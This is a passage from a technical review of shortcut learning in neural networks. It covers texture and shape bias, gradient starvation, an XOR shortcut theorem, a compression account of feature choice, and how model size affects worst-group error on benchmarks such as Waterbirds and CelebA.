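The evidence about volume is weaker. Scale and shape are in the opposite order in the last column. The test measures how far a network can be shifted from one solution before gradient descent stops returning it there, which is different from the volume of all solutions of that type. Because the result depends on gradient descent, it also can't show whether the preference comes from the architecture or from the training method.

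### Texture against shape

The best-known natural example of such a preference is for texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested convolutional networks (CNNs) on pictures in which texture and shape indicated different objects, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. They made 1,280 of these pictures with software that redraws one image in the style of another.

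People and networks had to assign each picture to one of 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, chose the shape 22.1% of the time, and three other networks did so between 17.2% and 42.9% of the time.

Texture is predictive in ImageNet. A network that could only use squares of 9 × 9 pixels, and so couldn't relate distant parts of an object, still had the right label among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

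Geirhos and colleagues then gave every training picture the style of a randomly chosen painting, so texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified images by shape 81% of the time in the conflict test, compared with 22% after ordinary training. The same architecture can therefore learn to use shape when texture is uninformative.

### The dispute over the conflict test

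*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that the conflict test was unfair to shape. The style software copied colours and small pieces of outline along with the texture. It also spread the texture over the background, so the texture covered a larger area than the object. People answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape.

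The objection about area is consistent with the evidence on availability. Hermann and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which networks classified images by shape more often as the background texture became fainter.

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. They cut pictures into a grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt shape, smoothed fine detail to reduce texture, and converted them to greyscale to remove colour. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each network kept, with 20 human participants for comparison.

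| | Shape disrupted, 3 × 3 grid | Shape disrupted, 6 × 6 grid | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
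| CLIP (trained on images with captions) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy on images without fine texture, but lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy when the 6 × 6 shuffle broke up small parts of the object. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape, such as an ear or a wheel. The same architecture lost much less accuracy with modern training, though other convolutional networks such as EfficientNet remained sensitive to the shuffle.

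A network can favour texture when it conflicts with shape, yet lose little accuracy when texture is missing, so these results contradict the conflict test less directly than the two titles suggest. Suppose a network gives 1 point to the label that matches a picture's shape and 2 points to the label that matches its texture. On a normal picture, both match the correct label, which gets 3 points. Without texture, the correct label still gets 1 point, and the network is right. If shape and texture conflict, the texture label gets 2 points and the shape label gets 1, so the network chooses the texture label.

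The removal test has its own weaknesses. Smoothing leaves some texture behind, and shuffling creates artificial edges between the pieces. The researchers also chose most of the pictures because a ResNet-50 had classified them with high confidence. But their criticisms of the original pictures are convincing, and later work has added to them.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many of the conflict pictures are hard to recognise. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could choose any of their usual labels, their top answer matched the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%, so it usually matched neither. Kim and colleagues also object to scoring networks by a ratio, because a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

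They built a new test from ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. It measures how highly a network ranks the correct label when a picture contains clear shape or texture information. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the original conflict pictures. This difference shows that the strength of the reported texture bias depends heavily on the test. The new score also depends on how hard the chosen shapes and textures are to recognise, so it doesn't prove that ResNet-50 treats the two equally in ordinary photographs.

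The type of image also affects which features a network uses. Burgert and colleagues found that the same ResNet-50 architecture depended much more on texture when trained on aerial and satellite images than when trained on everyday photographs. Networks trained on medical images generally depended more on colour. Texture may be the intended feature when the task is to tell a field from a residential area, so using it isn't always a shortcut.

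### Global shape in current vision models

There is much better evidence that many networks trained on ImageNet labels make poor use of the overall arrangement of an object's parts than that convolutional networks are texture-biased in general. Researchers no longer have good grounds for the broader claim. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested the narrower one in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, using sets of 16 square pieces that can be arranged to form either of two objects, such as a wolf or an elephant. A network scores a point only if it recognises both objects, which random guessing among the nine categories would achieve about once in 81 attempts.

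ResNet-50 recognised both objects in 16.67% of pairs. A vision transformer trained on labelled images reached 23.61%, so replacing the convolutional architecture didn't solve the problem. SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained on images paired with text, reached 77.78%, although the two transformers had nearly the same ImageNet accuracy (about 75% and 76%). SigLIP's higher score could come from the amount and variety of its training data as well as from the text. DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, scored 61.11%. The best of the 86 models came close to human performance.

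Training on pictures with random painting styles greatly raised shape bias in the conflict test but had little effect on this score. A network can therefore become less dependent on texture without getting better at relating an object's parts. DINOv2 does relate distant parts. Its score fell sharply when Doshi and colleagues let its middle layers compare only nearby patches, but changed little when those layers could compare only distant ones.

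Models with higher scores also tended to rely more on the object and less on the background in a separate test. In the image models studied, better use of shape doesn't require giving up texture. Kim and colleagues found that OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) and DINOv2 both favoured shape on their test, and that within each family the more accurate models recognised both shapes and textures better. None of these texture and shape studies covers the 2026 chat models that accept images.

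## How an easy feature holds back the intended one, and when more data helps

A network has room for many features, so it can learn both an easy one and the intended one. But gradient descent learns from errors, and an easy feature that works on most training examples leaves few errors to learn from. Whether the network eventually learns the intended feature too depends largely on how many training examples the easy one gets wrong.

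### An XOR problem with a shortcut

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a version of this for a two-layer ReLU network. Each example has d inputs, each +1 or −1, and the label is y = −x₁x₂, which is +1 if the first two inputs differ and −1 if they are the same. This "exclusive or" (XOR) function is the intended feature. The third input is the shortcut, and it equals the label in a fraction 1 − λ of examples. The remaining inputs are random.

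If λ is 0.1, the average of yx₃ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which is the shortcut's correlation with the label. XOR is a parity function of two inputs, so neither x₁ nor x₂ correlates with the label on its own. A neuron's first gradients follow these correlations, so they favour the shortcut.

Even at the start of training, a neuron gets a weak gradient towards XOR. As in the sparse parity task, its random weights make it active slightly more often on some combinations of the relevant inputs than on others. With 100 inputs and typical random weights, the gradient towards XOR is about 0.04 times the neuron's outgoing weight, while the gradient towards the shortcut is about 0.4 times that weight. With 10,000 inputs, the gradient towards XOR falls to about 0.004 times the outgoing weight, while the gradient towards the shortcut stays the same.

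Training then goes through three phases. In the first, which is very short, each neuron's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as its outgoing weight, so that a positive x₃ raises the network's score and a negative one lowers it. In the second, the shortcut weight grows exponentially. The XOR weights also grow, but they grow so little at first that they are still tiny when the network's answers already follow the shortcut on almost every example. In the third, which takes up most of training, the shortcut weight grows more and more slowly, and the XOR weights almost stop growing.

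LaBonte and Muthukumar call the examples on which the shortcut is right the majority group and the others the minority group. They prove that as d grows, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority group and to 0 on the minority group, as it would if the network used only the shortcut. This happens even when training is long enough for the same kind of network to learn XOR from data with no shortcut. Glasgow proved in 2024 that such learning takes about d examples, multiplied by some logarithmic factors. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem is more realistic than most in that it covers ordinary training of both layers and doesn't assume that the features stay fixed.

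The theorem assumes an extreme correlation. The share of examples that are exceptions to the shortcut, λ, must shrink faster than 1/log d as the number of inputs, d, grows. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a dataset in which 10% of examples remain exceptions however many inputs there are. Only the last phase needs this assumption. The proof also assumes that the network sees fresh examples at every step and that there is only one shortcut and one intended feature.

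### When a fixed share of examples are exceptions

The shortcut can't keep growing if λ stays fixed. With the logistic loss, an example's weight in the gradient is 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m is its margin (the score times the correct label). The weight is 0.5 at a margin of zero, about 0.1 at a margin of 2.2, and about 0.9 at a margin of −2.2, where the example is misclassified.

If λ is 0.1, the shortcut stops growing when its score reaches about 2.2. At that point, the majority makes up 90% of the examples and each has a weight of 0.1, so they push the shortcut's score up with a strength of 0.09. The minority makes up 10% and each has a weight of 0.9, so they push it down with the same strength. Both groups strengthen XOR, because XOR classifies every example correctly. Their combined strength is 0.18, compared with 0.5 at the start of training, so XOR is learned more slowly than it would be alone,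 but it keeps growing.

For one idealised neuron that has reached this balance, LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate how long the XOR weight takes to overtake the shortcut weight:

steps × step size = log(√γ / w) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ), where γ = log((1 − λ)/λ)

Here w is the initial XOR weight, and γ is the score at which the shortcut stops growing. The table uses w = 0.001 and a step size of 0.05.

| λ | Correlation of shortcut and label | Strength of the pull towards XOR, relative to the start of training | Steps until XOR overtakes |
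|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 36% | about 370 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 4% | about 1,700 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.4% | about 11,400 |

These times don't include the steps the shortcut takes to reach its balance, and nobody has proved the result for a whole network. The simulations are consistent with it, though. In networks with ten neurons and 100 inputs, XOR stayed suppressed when λ was small, but several neurons learned it after about 500 steps when λ was large enough. In separate runs with 50 neurons and a large λ, the networks eventually classified both groups perfectly.

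The ten-neuron networks kept the shortcut even after learning XOR. Their neurons split into two sets. One set had large weights on XOR and small weights on the shortcut, and the other had the reverse. If larger networks also keep both features, designers could repair them by retraining only the last layer. LaBonte and Muthukumar describe their evidence on fixed λ as preliminary.

### Gradient starvation

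The slowdown in the XOR model is an example of gradient starvation, in which examples that a network already fits stop supplying the gradient it would need to learn other features. An example with a margin of 5 has about 1/75 of the weight in the gradient that it had at a margin of zero. If grass alone gives most cow pictures a margin of 5, the network can learn very little about cows from those pictures, even though the cows are clearly visible.

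Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the term. They consider two features that appear only in one class, so either is enough to identify it. The first appears in every example of the class, and the second in only a fraction of them. Training stops when the network gives every example of the class at least 99.99% confidence. They then calculate an upper limit on its confidence for an input that contains only the second feature:

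| Share of the class with the second feature | Highest possible confidence from that feature alone |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 20% | 86% |
| 10% | 72% |
| 1% | 52% |

The limit arises because the second feature's contribution to the score is at most the first feature's contribution multiplied by the fraction of examples that contain the second feature. At 99.99% confidence, the first feature contributes about 9.2, so a second feature present in 10% of examples contributes at most 0.92. For the second feature alone to give 99% confidence, it would have to contribute 4.6, so the first would have to contribute at least 46, which corresponds to an error probability of about 10⁻²⁰ on ordinary examples. Training for longer hardly helps, because the score grows more slowly than the logarithm of training time. The proof makes strong assumptions, including that the two classes activate different neurons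 from the start.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues also made the dogs brighter and the cats darker in a set of photographs. A network trained on these pictures scored 100% on test pictures altered in the same way, but 43.2% on the original versions, which is worse than guessing. They attribute this to starvation, because brightness was present in every picture while features such as whiskers were less frequent. The network did use brightness, but brightness is very easy to extract, so its availability could explain much of the result. The network may still have learned something about whiskers that a stronger brightness signal outweighed.

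*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) isolated the effect more cleanly with two classes of points on a plane. When no straight line separated the classes, a network with 500 hidden neurons learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, so that the horizontal coordinate alone was just enough to separate the classes, and the network used only that coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser didn't restore the curved boundary.

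They say that one feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the network's response to the second at the end of training. For lazy training with the logistic loss and weight decay, they prove that a stronger feature starves a weaker one if the two are slightly mixed together in the examples. "Feature" here means a direction picked out by the network's tangent kernel, which need not match anything a person would name. The result complements the XOR theorem, which covers networks whose features change during training.

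### Testing starvation by changing the loss

If starvation causes a network to neglect a feature, a change to the objective should make the network learn it. Pezeshki and colleagues replaced weight decay with a penalty on the squared size of the network's output, a method called spectral decoupling. Weight decay discourages weak features because they need larger weights to produce the same output. Penalising the output instead removes this disadvantage and discourages the network from becoming extremely confident based on one feature.

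They tested it on Colored MNIST, a set of red or green handwritten digits in which the task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9. The colour agreed with the label in 80% of the training pictures from one source and 90% of those from another, but in only 10% of the test pictures. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a network that used only the digit's shape could score at most 75%.

| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
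|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.1% | 23.7% |
| Spectral decoupling | 70.0% | 68.4% |
| Ordinary, on greyscale pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The decoupled network had still learned to use colour. Given blank coloured pictures, it classified them by colour as the ordinary network did, but with much less confidence, so shape could outweigh colour when both were present.

This is weaker evidence for starvation than it appears, because colour predicted the training labels better than shape did, so even an ideal classifier would have relied on it. The decoupled network reached 70.0% training accuracy, which is lower than it could have achieved with colour alone. Nothing in the training data would justify preferring that network, and Pezeshki and colleagues had to use the test environment to choose the strength of the penalty. They acknowledge this, and present the result as a sign that the method gives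 some control over which features a network learns.

A test on photographs of celebrities is more convincing, because the label was hair colour, which was also the intended feature. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training pictures. An ordinary network was right on 94.6% of all test pictures but on only 40.4% of the blond men. With a variant of spectral decoupling, the figures were 91.6% and 83.2%. The variant required extra tuning, with four settings to choose, but the same training pictures clearly contained enough information for a network to do much better on blond men.

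An easy feature doesn't always starve the intended one permanently. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) report that a network trained on two-class Colored MNIST learned colour quickly, but the digit later became the dominant feature. They treat the intended feature as one that always gives the correct label, whereas noisy labels in the previous experiment made shape less reliable than colour. Adding random noise to the pictures strengthened the shortcut bias, and using smaller batches reduced it. Their theory links full-batch gradient descent to the shortcut and small batches to the intended feature. But it assumes that separate subnetworks for the two features already exist, which is part of what needs explaining.

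Starvation can also be useful when the dominant feature still works on new data, because it keeps the network from overfitting to weaker features. Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that this is one reason over-parameterised networks generalise.

### Learning as compression

Starvation describes what happens during training. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict which feature a network will use after training, given the size of its dataset. The paper compares learning to sending the labels, in as few bits as possible, to someone who already has the inputs. The sender first describes a model and then uses it to encode the labels. A label to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so it takes 1 bit at 50% and about 0.15 bits at 90%.

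After removing the part of the cost that no model can avoid, the best choice is the model with the lowest value of

model cost + N × excess data cost

The model cost is the number of bits needed to describe the model. N is the number of training examples, and the excess data cost is the average number of extra bits per label compared with using the true probabilities. The sender transmits the model once but the extra bits for every example, so a crude model is best for a small dataset and a more accurate one becomes worthwhile as N grows.

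The most accurate model isn't always the one people want. Marty and colleagues assume the data comes from several environments, such as camera sites, where shortcuts are linked to the labels in different ways. A robust model uses only features that work in every environment. An environment-dependent model also identifies where an example came from and uses whatever predicts the label there. For example, it might recognise a particular camera's view and predict the animals that usually appear there. This improves its predictions at familiar sites but is useless or harmful at a new one.

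The table shows how the balance changes, with invented costs.

| Model | Model cost (bits) | Excess per label (bits) | Total at N = 1,000 | Total at N = 10,000 | Total at N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 100 | 0.30 | 400 | 3,100 | 300,100 |
| Robust | 1,000 | 0.05 | 1,050 | 1,500 | 51,000 |
| Environment-dependent | 5,000 | 0.01 | 5,010 | 5,100 | 15,000 |

The robust model takes 900 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.25 bits per label, so it gives a shorter total description of model and labels after 900/0.25 = 3,600 examples. The environment-dependent model takes another 4,000 bits to describe and saves another 0.04 bits per label, so it gives the shortest total after 4,000/0.04 = 100,000 examples. Between those two sizes, the robust model gives the shortest total. Collecting more data therefore makes a network more robust as the training set grows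 past 3,600 examples, but less robust as it grows past 100,000.

If the shortcut were better, with an excess of only 0.055 bits, the robust model would need 180,000 examples to beat it. By then the environment-dependent model would already beat both, so the robust model would never be the best choice at any dataset size.

### Why exceptions matter more than the size of the dataset

In the XOR problem, the XOR model predicts every label, so its excess is zero. The shortcut is wrong in a fraction λ of cases, so its excess is −λ log₂ λ − (1 − λ) log₂(1 − λ). If the XOR model takes 900 more bits to describe (another invented figure), it gives the shorter total description after about 1,900 examples when λ is 0.1, about 11,100 when λ is 0.01, and about 78,900 when λ is 0.001. Those datasets contain about 190, 110 and 80 exceptions, so the number of exceptions needed varies much less than the number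 of examples. With no exceptions, both models have zero excess and the shortcut gives the shorter description however much data there is, as in the earlier dataset where every cow stands on grass.

Both accounts therefore predict that rarer exceptions delay the intended feature. They differ on what happens if designers discard some of the examples on which the shortcut works, so that exceptions make up a larger share of the rest. LaBonte and Muthukumar cite experiments in which this improved accuracy on minority examples, and their analysis of early training predicts that it slows the learning of the shortcut. The compression formula instead predicts that discarding examples can favour the shortcut. With 150 exceptions among 15,000 examples, the shortcut's excess is about 1,210 bits, more than the 900 bits needed for XOR. If designers keep all the exceptions but only 1,350 of the other examples,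 the excess falls to about 700 bits, and the shortcut again gives the better compression. An ideal compressor is probably a poor guide to this intervention, because it ignores how gradient descent reaches its solution.

### The Colored MNIST test

To test the formula on real networks, Marty and colleagues estimated the model cost of each feature. They scrambled the other features and trained networks on larger and larger amounts of this data. At each size, they measured how much worse the network predicted the next block of examples than a fully trained one would. The sum of these differences is an estimate of the model cost, so a feature counts as simple if a network can learn it from few examples.

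They then built their own version of Colored MNIST and trained new networks on datasets of different sizes with all the features present. In one set-up, the digit's shape always gave the correct label and its colour agreed with the label 75% of the time. As the formula predicted, networks trained on little data relied on colour, while those trained on more data relied on shape.

The second set-up tested the upper end of the window. Shape now agreed with only 85% of the labels. Half the pictures came from each of two environments, and the link between colour and label was reversed from one to the other, so colour alone did not predict the label. Each picture also had a watermark in its last column of pixels, drawn at random from 50 patterns that belonged to its environment. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify the environment, combine it with the colour, and predict every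 label. This is another XOR problem, but here the intended feature, shape, is simpler than the unwanted combination of environment and colour.

The networks relied more on shape as the dataset grew to intermediate sizes, then less as it grew further and they switched to the watermark. This additional data improved their label predictions on data from the same source but made them worse at using the digit.

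The researchers repeated the tests with different amounts of noise and numbers of watermarks. Networks switched to shape with less data when colour was less reliable, and needed more data to switch away from the watermark when there were more watermark patterns. Across these settings, the predicted and observed dataset sizes at which networks switched had a correlation of 0.976. This is impressive, but the prediction isn't fully independent of the outcome, because the researchers measured each feature's description length by how quickly networks learned it alone. The test therefore shows that learning speeds for separate features predict which one a network uses when both are available, but not that networks minimise description length in any deeper sense.

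The real networks also switched gradually, while the formula predicts a sudden change. Marty and colleagues say this is because each of their candidate models uses a separate set of features, whereas a real network can combine a partly learned shape detector with some remaining use of colour. Most practical tasks have many partly reliable features, and they haven't yet extended the theory to these tasks. They also suggest that pretraining on varied data could make complex features easier to learn, so that a network needs fewer examples to reach the robust solution. By the same reasoning, pretraining could also make an environment-dependent solution easier to learn.

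The formula contains the number of examples but not the number of parameters. Marty and colleagues used the same architecture in every test, with two hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 853,000 parameters, so only the amount of data can explain the switches. The full collection contains 280,000 digits, so the network was over-parameterised at every dataset size. A wider network might learn all the features from fewer examples, but the window would move up or down depending on which feature the extra width helped most.

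## Whether larger networks rely on shortcuts more

Experiments that vary a network's size have had mixed results on whether larger networks rely on shortcuts more. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) found that larger networks did much worse than small ones on examples where the shortcut fails. Later studies mostly found that size does no harm and sometimes helps. Much of the difference comes from how researchers trained their networks. Size did the most harm when they tried to counter the shortcut by giving extra weight to the examples where it fails.

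### Waterbirds, CelebA and worst-group error

Most of these studies use Waterbirds, the bird pictures from Hermann and colleagues' tests, and CelebA, the celebrity photographs from the spectral decoupling test. The makers of Waterbirds cut birds out of one set of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from another, mostly matching the background to the type of bird. The training set has four groups:

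| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The counts come from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022). That paper lists the two types of bird the other way round, but Sagawa and colleagues confirm that waterbirds on land are the smallest group. The background matches the bird in 95% of the pictures.

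In CelebA, a network can use gender as a shortcut for predicting hair colour, because about 14% of the pictures show blond women but only about 1% show blond men.

A Waterbirds classifier that used only the background would be wrong on 5% of pictures like those in the training set, but it would misclassify every waterbird on land. Researchers therefore measure the error rate in each group separately and report the highest, called the worst-group error. Some papers instead report worst-group accuracy, which is 100% minus the worst-group error.

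### What happened when exceptions got more weight

Sagawa and colleagues trained their networks with group reweighting, which divides each example's loss by its group's share of the training set so that all four groups count equally. On Waterbirds, this gives an image of a waterbird on land about 62 times as much weight as an image of a landbird on land.

For CelebA, they trained a ten-layer convolutional network and increased its width from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed each picture through an 18-layer network already trained on ImageNet. They then computed up to 10,000 random nonlinear combinations of its outputs and trained only the weights on those combinations.

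| | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Best small model, worst-group training error | 12.4% | 17.7% |
| Best small model, worst-group test error | 25.6% | 26.6% |
| Models with no training errors, worst-group test error | over 60% | 42.4% at best |

Larger networks had lower average test error on both datasets. The largest CelebA networks correctly classified every blond man in the training set but misclassified most of those in the test set. Sagawa and colleagues describe this as memorising the exceptions.

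Without reweighting, the same models had a worst-group error above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds, whatever their size. The small models did better than the large ones only with reweighting. The experiment shows that increasing model size can cancel the benefit of reweighting, which is a narrower claim than that larger networks rely on shortcuts more.

The logistic loss explains why the benefit disappears. At a large margin m, the loss is about e⁻ᵐ, so multiplying it by 62 has the same effect as lowering m by 4.1. A small model can't fit every example, so its margins stay modest and a difference of 4.1 matters a lot. A model that fits every example can keep increasing all its margins until 4.1 is negligible. Linear models then reach the same maximum-margin solution with or without reweighting.

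If this explanation is right, reweighting should work again when something stops a large model from fitting every example. Sagawa and colleagues tested this with strong weight decay, and worst-group error in the large reweighted models fell considerably, but the best model on CelebA was still small.

### Why the shortcut leaves less to memorise

A network that fits every training example could use the intended feature and memorise only the examples for which that feature gives the wrong label. Sagawa and colleagues built an artificial dataset of 3,000 examples to find out why large models didn't do this. The shortcut agrees with the label in 90% of the examples. Each example contains 100 noisy measurements of the intended feature, with a variance of 100, and 100 measurements of the shortcut, with a variance of 1.

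Averaging 100 measurements divides the variance by 100. The average for the intended feature is therefore centred on +1 or −1, depending on the label, with a standard deviation of 1. It has the wrong sign in 15.9% of cases, or about 476 of the 3,000 examples. The average for the shortcut has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so its sign almost always matches the shortcut's. But the shortcut differs from the label in 300 examples. A model that relies on the shortcut must therefore memorise about 300 examples, compared with about 476 for one that relies on the intended feature.

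As in the earlier case of benign overfitting, each memorised example needs its own correction, which lengthens the weight vector. Training that favours the shortest weight vector therefore tends to favour the feature with fewer exceptions to memorise.

The comparison of 300 with 476 is only a rough guide, because a model can use both features at once and some examples need a larger correction than others. But it predicts the direction of the results well. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of very large models levelled off at around 55%. When the researchers made the shortcut agree with the label in only half the examples, relying on it would have left 1,500 examples to memorise, and large models then had the lowest worst-group error. Increasing model size also stopped raising the worst-group error when they made the shortcut noisy enough.

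Sagawa and colleagues prove a similar result for a linear model with one intended input, one shortcut input and many inputs that contain only noise. The worst-group error is at least two thirds with enough noise inputs, but it can be less than a quarter with no noise inputs and unlimited data. The proof requires the shortcut to fail on at least 100 examples but on no more than one in 2,001, so it applies only to datasets with more than 200,000 examples. It shows that size can raise worst-group error but doesn't predict by how much on CelebA or Waterbirds.

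The argument also depends on the two features being equally easy to extract and the intended one being noisier. These assumptions don't fit photographs very well. A bird's shape reliably indicates its type, and a network probably makes little use of it because the background is easier to extract. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that an intended feature could be accurate but more complex, and leave that case for later work.

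There is some evidence that real networks memorise training examples. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025), You, Dai and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and switched off up to three channels (groups of weights that act as one feature detector), choosing those with the largest effect on a group's loss. This changed training accuracy by up to 12 percentage points in the two minority groups and by at most 2.2 points in the majority groups. Minority test accuracy stayed relatively stable, as expected if the channels stored particular training pictures. *FairDropout* (2025) reports that minority examples in CelebA also depend on fewer neurons than majority examples.

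But the ResNet-50 had correctly classified only 48% and 70% of the training pictures in the two minority groups, so it had not memorised many of them. The pictures it did classify correctly may also have had small margins, and almost any damage to a network would change those answers first. The experiment is consistent with memorisation but doesn't show that memorisation caused the errors on new pictures.

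### Larger networks with ordinary training

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, studied the more common case where designers don't know the groups and so can't reweight them. They trained image and language networks of many depths and widths, starting from either random or pretrained weights. Their tasks included Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, the network has to decide whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The shortcut is a negation word such as "never", which often appears in contradictions.

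Larger networks generally didn't have higher worst-group error. When networks started from random weights, the error stayed about the same as size increased. Larger pretrained networks had lower error on Waterbirds and MultiNLI but not on CelebA. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet with 152 layers had a worst-group error about 18% lower than one with 18 layers.

These results are consistent with those of Sagawa and colleagues, who also found that size made little difference on the worst group without reweighting. In both studies, an ordinary small network could already rely so heavily on the shortcut that a larger one has little room to do worse. The new finding is that larger pretrained networks did better. Pretraining may give them better features for recognising birds before training on Waterbirds, but the study didn't test why they improved.

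Training methods still matter for pretrained networks. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned image and language models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. They balanced the classes instead of the groups so that, for example, blond and non-blond people counted equally. This requires only the ordinary labels. They compared three ways to balance the classes: discarding examples from the larger class, drawing examples from the smaller class more often, and giving the smaller class more weight in the loss.

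With the right balancing method for each dataset, larger models generally had a lower worst-group error. The error fell by up to 12 percentage points among models that fitted every training example and by up to 40 points among those that didn't. Without balancing, or with the wrong method, larger models did no better or did worse. They did worse most clearly on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, where the shortcut is a mention of a group such as women or Muslims.

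LaBonte and colleagues also found that the benefit of balancing could disappear during training. On CelebA and CivilComments, drawing the smaller class more often or giving it more weight lowered worst-group error at first, but the error later rose to about the level reached without balancing. They believe the networks overfitted to the few blond men, whose pictures had an outsized influence on training. Sagawa and colleagues saw something similar in large reweighted models. LaBonte and colleagues trained on CelebA for about three times as long as is standard, and stopping at a well-chosen earlier point seemed to reduce the problem.

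Architecture also affected the results. On CelebA, larger ConvNeXt-V2 models (a modern convolutional design) improved with class balancing. ResNets of all sizes also improved, but larger ones gained no more than smaller ones.

### Size in recent vision-language models

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. These models learned from images paired with text. They classify a picture by choosing the closest match among descriptions such as "a photo of a sedan car", without training on the task itself.

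The researchers used ImageNet to measure overall accuracy, CelebA to study a single shortcut, and UrbanCars to study two. UrbanCars is a set of composite pictures in which the task is to tell urban types of car from country types. Both the background and another object in the picture, such as a traffic light or a cow, can be misleading.

| Test | Correlation with model size | Correlation with amount of training data | Average change when only model size increased |
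|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, overall accuracy | 0.68 | 0.59 | +2.6 points |
| CelebA, worst-group accuracy | 0.48 | 0.57 | −0.6 points |
| UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy | 0.05 | 0.41 | −4.2 points |

The last column is the most informative about size because it comes from 26 comparisons between models that differed only in size, whereas larger models often also have more or better training data. On CelebA, the larger model was worse in 16 of the comparisons, but the average difference was tiny. On UrbanCars, 12 comparisons favoured the larger model and 13 the smaller one, so the average loss of 4.2 points doesn't show consistent harm. These results suggest that developers can't rely on size alone to fix these errors.

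Overall accuracy also predicted worst-group error poorly. Three models that scored between 83% and 85% on ImageNet had worst-group errors on UrbanCars of 14%, 26% and 69%.

Training data made a clearer difference. Models trained on a carefully filtered set of about 2 billion image-text pairs averaged 78.7% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered set of 2.5 billion. The two averages cover different models, so they don't show that filtering caused the whole gap, although Sarridis and colleagues attribute all of it to filtering. Still, comparisons between models with similar architectures also tended to favour larger and better-filtered datasets.

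This study doesn't test the memorisation argument, because the models never trained on CelebA or UrbanCars and had no exceptions in those datasets to memorise. A high worst-group error could also have causes other than a shortcut. For example, a model might match too few of the country cars to the word "jeep", whatever the background.

Results from other recent tests are also mixed. *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation* (2026) tested models on software diagrams whose arrows contradict what the names suggest, so a model has to use the picture instead of its prior knowledge. On one set of diagrams, larger models did better in the Qwen3 family but worse in the InternVL3.5 family. On another set, most of the larger open models did worse than those with 2 billion parameters. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models on 124 shortcuts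 found in realistic questions about images, and even the best models often relied on them. Fine-tuning on artificial examples helped with shortcuts that weren't in the fine-tuning data but lowered overall performance.

### Is the intended feature missing or only unused?

A network can fail on waterbirds in a forest because it never learned to recognise waterbirds, or because it recognises them but gives the background more weight. The Waterbirds experiment by Sagawa and colleagues could only test the second explanation, because the features came from a fixed pretrained network. Adding random combinations of those features couldn't have stopped the network from learning what a waterbird looks like. In the CelebA experiment, training could change the whole network, so either explanation is possible.

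To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird to different degrees. They then evaluated each fine-tuned network on ordinary test pictures and on the same birds against plain grey, which removed the shortcut.

| Training pictures | Worst-group error, ordinary pictures | Worst-group error, grey background |
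|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| Background matches in 95% | 26.2% | 6.3% |
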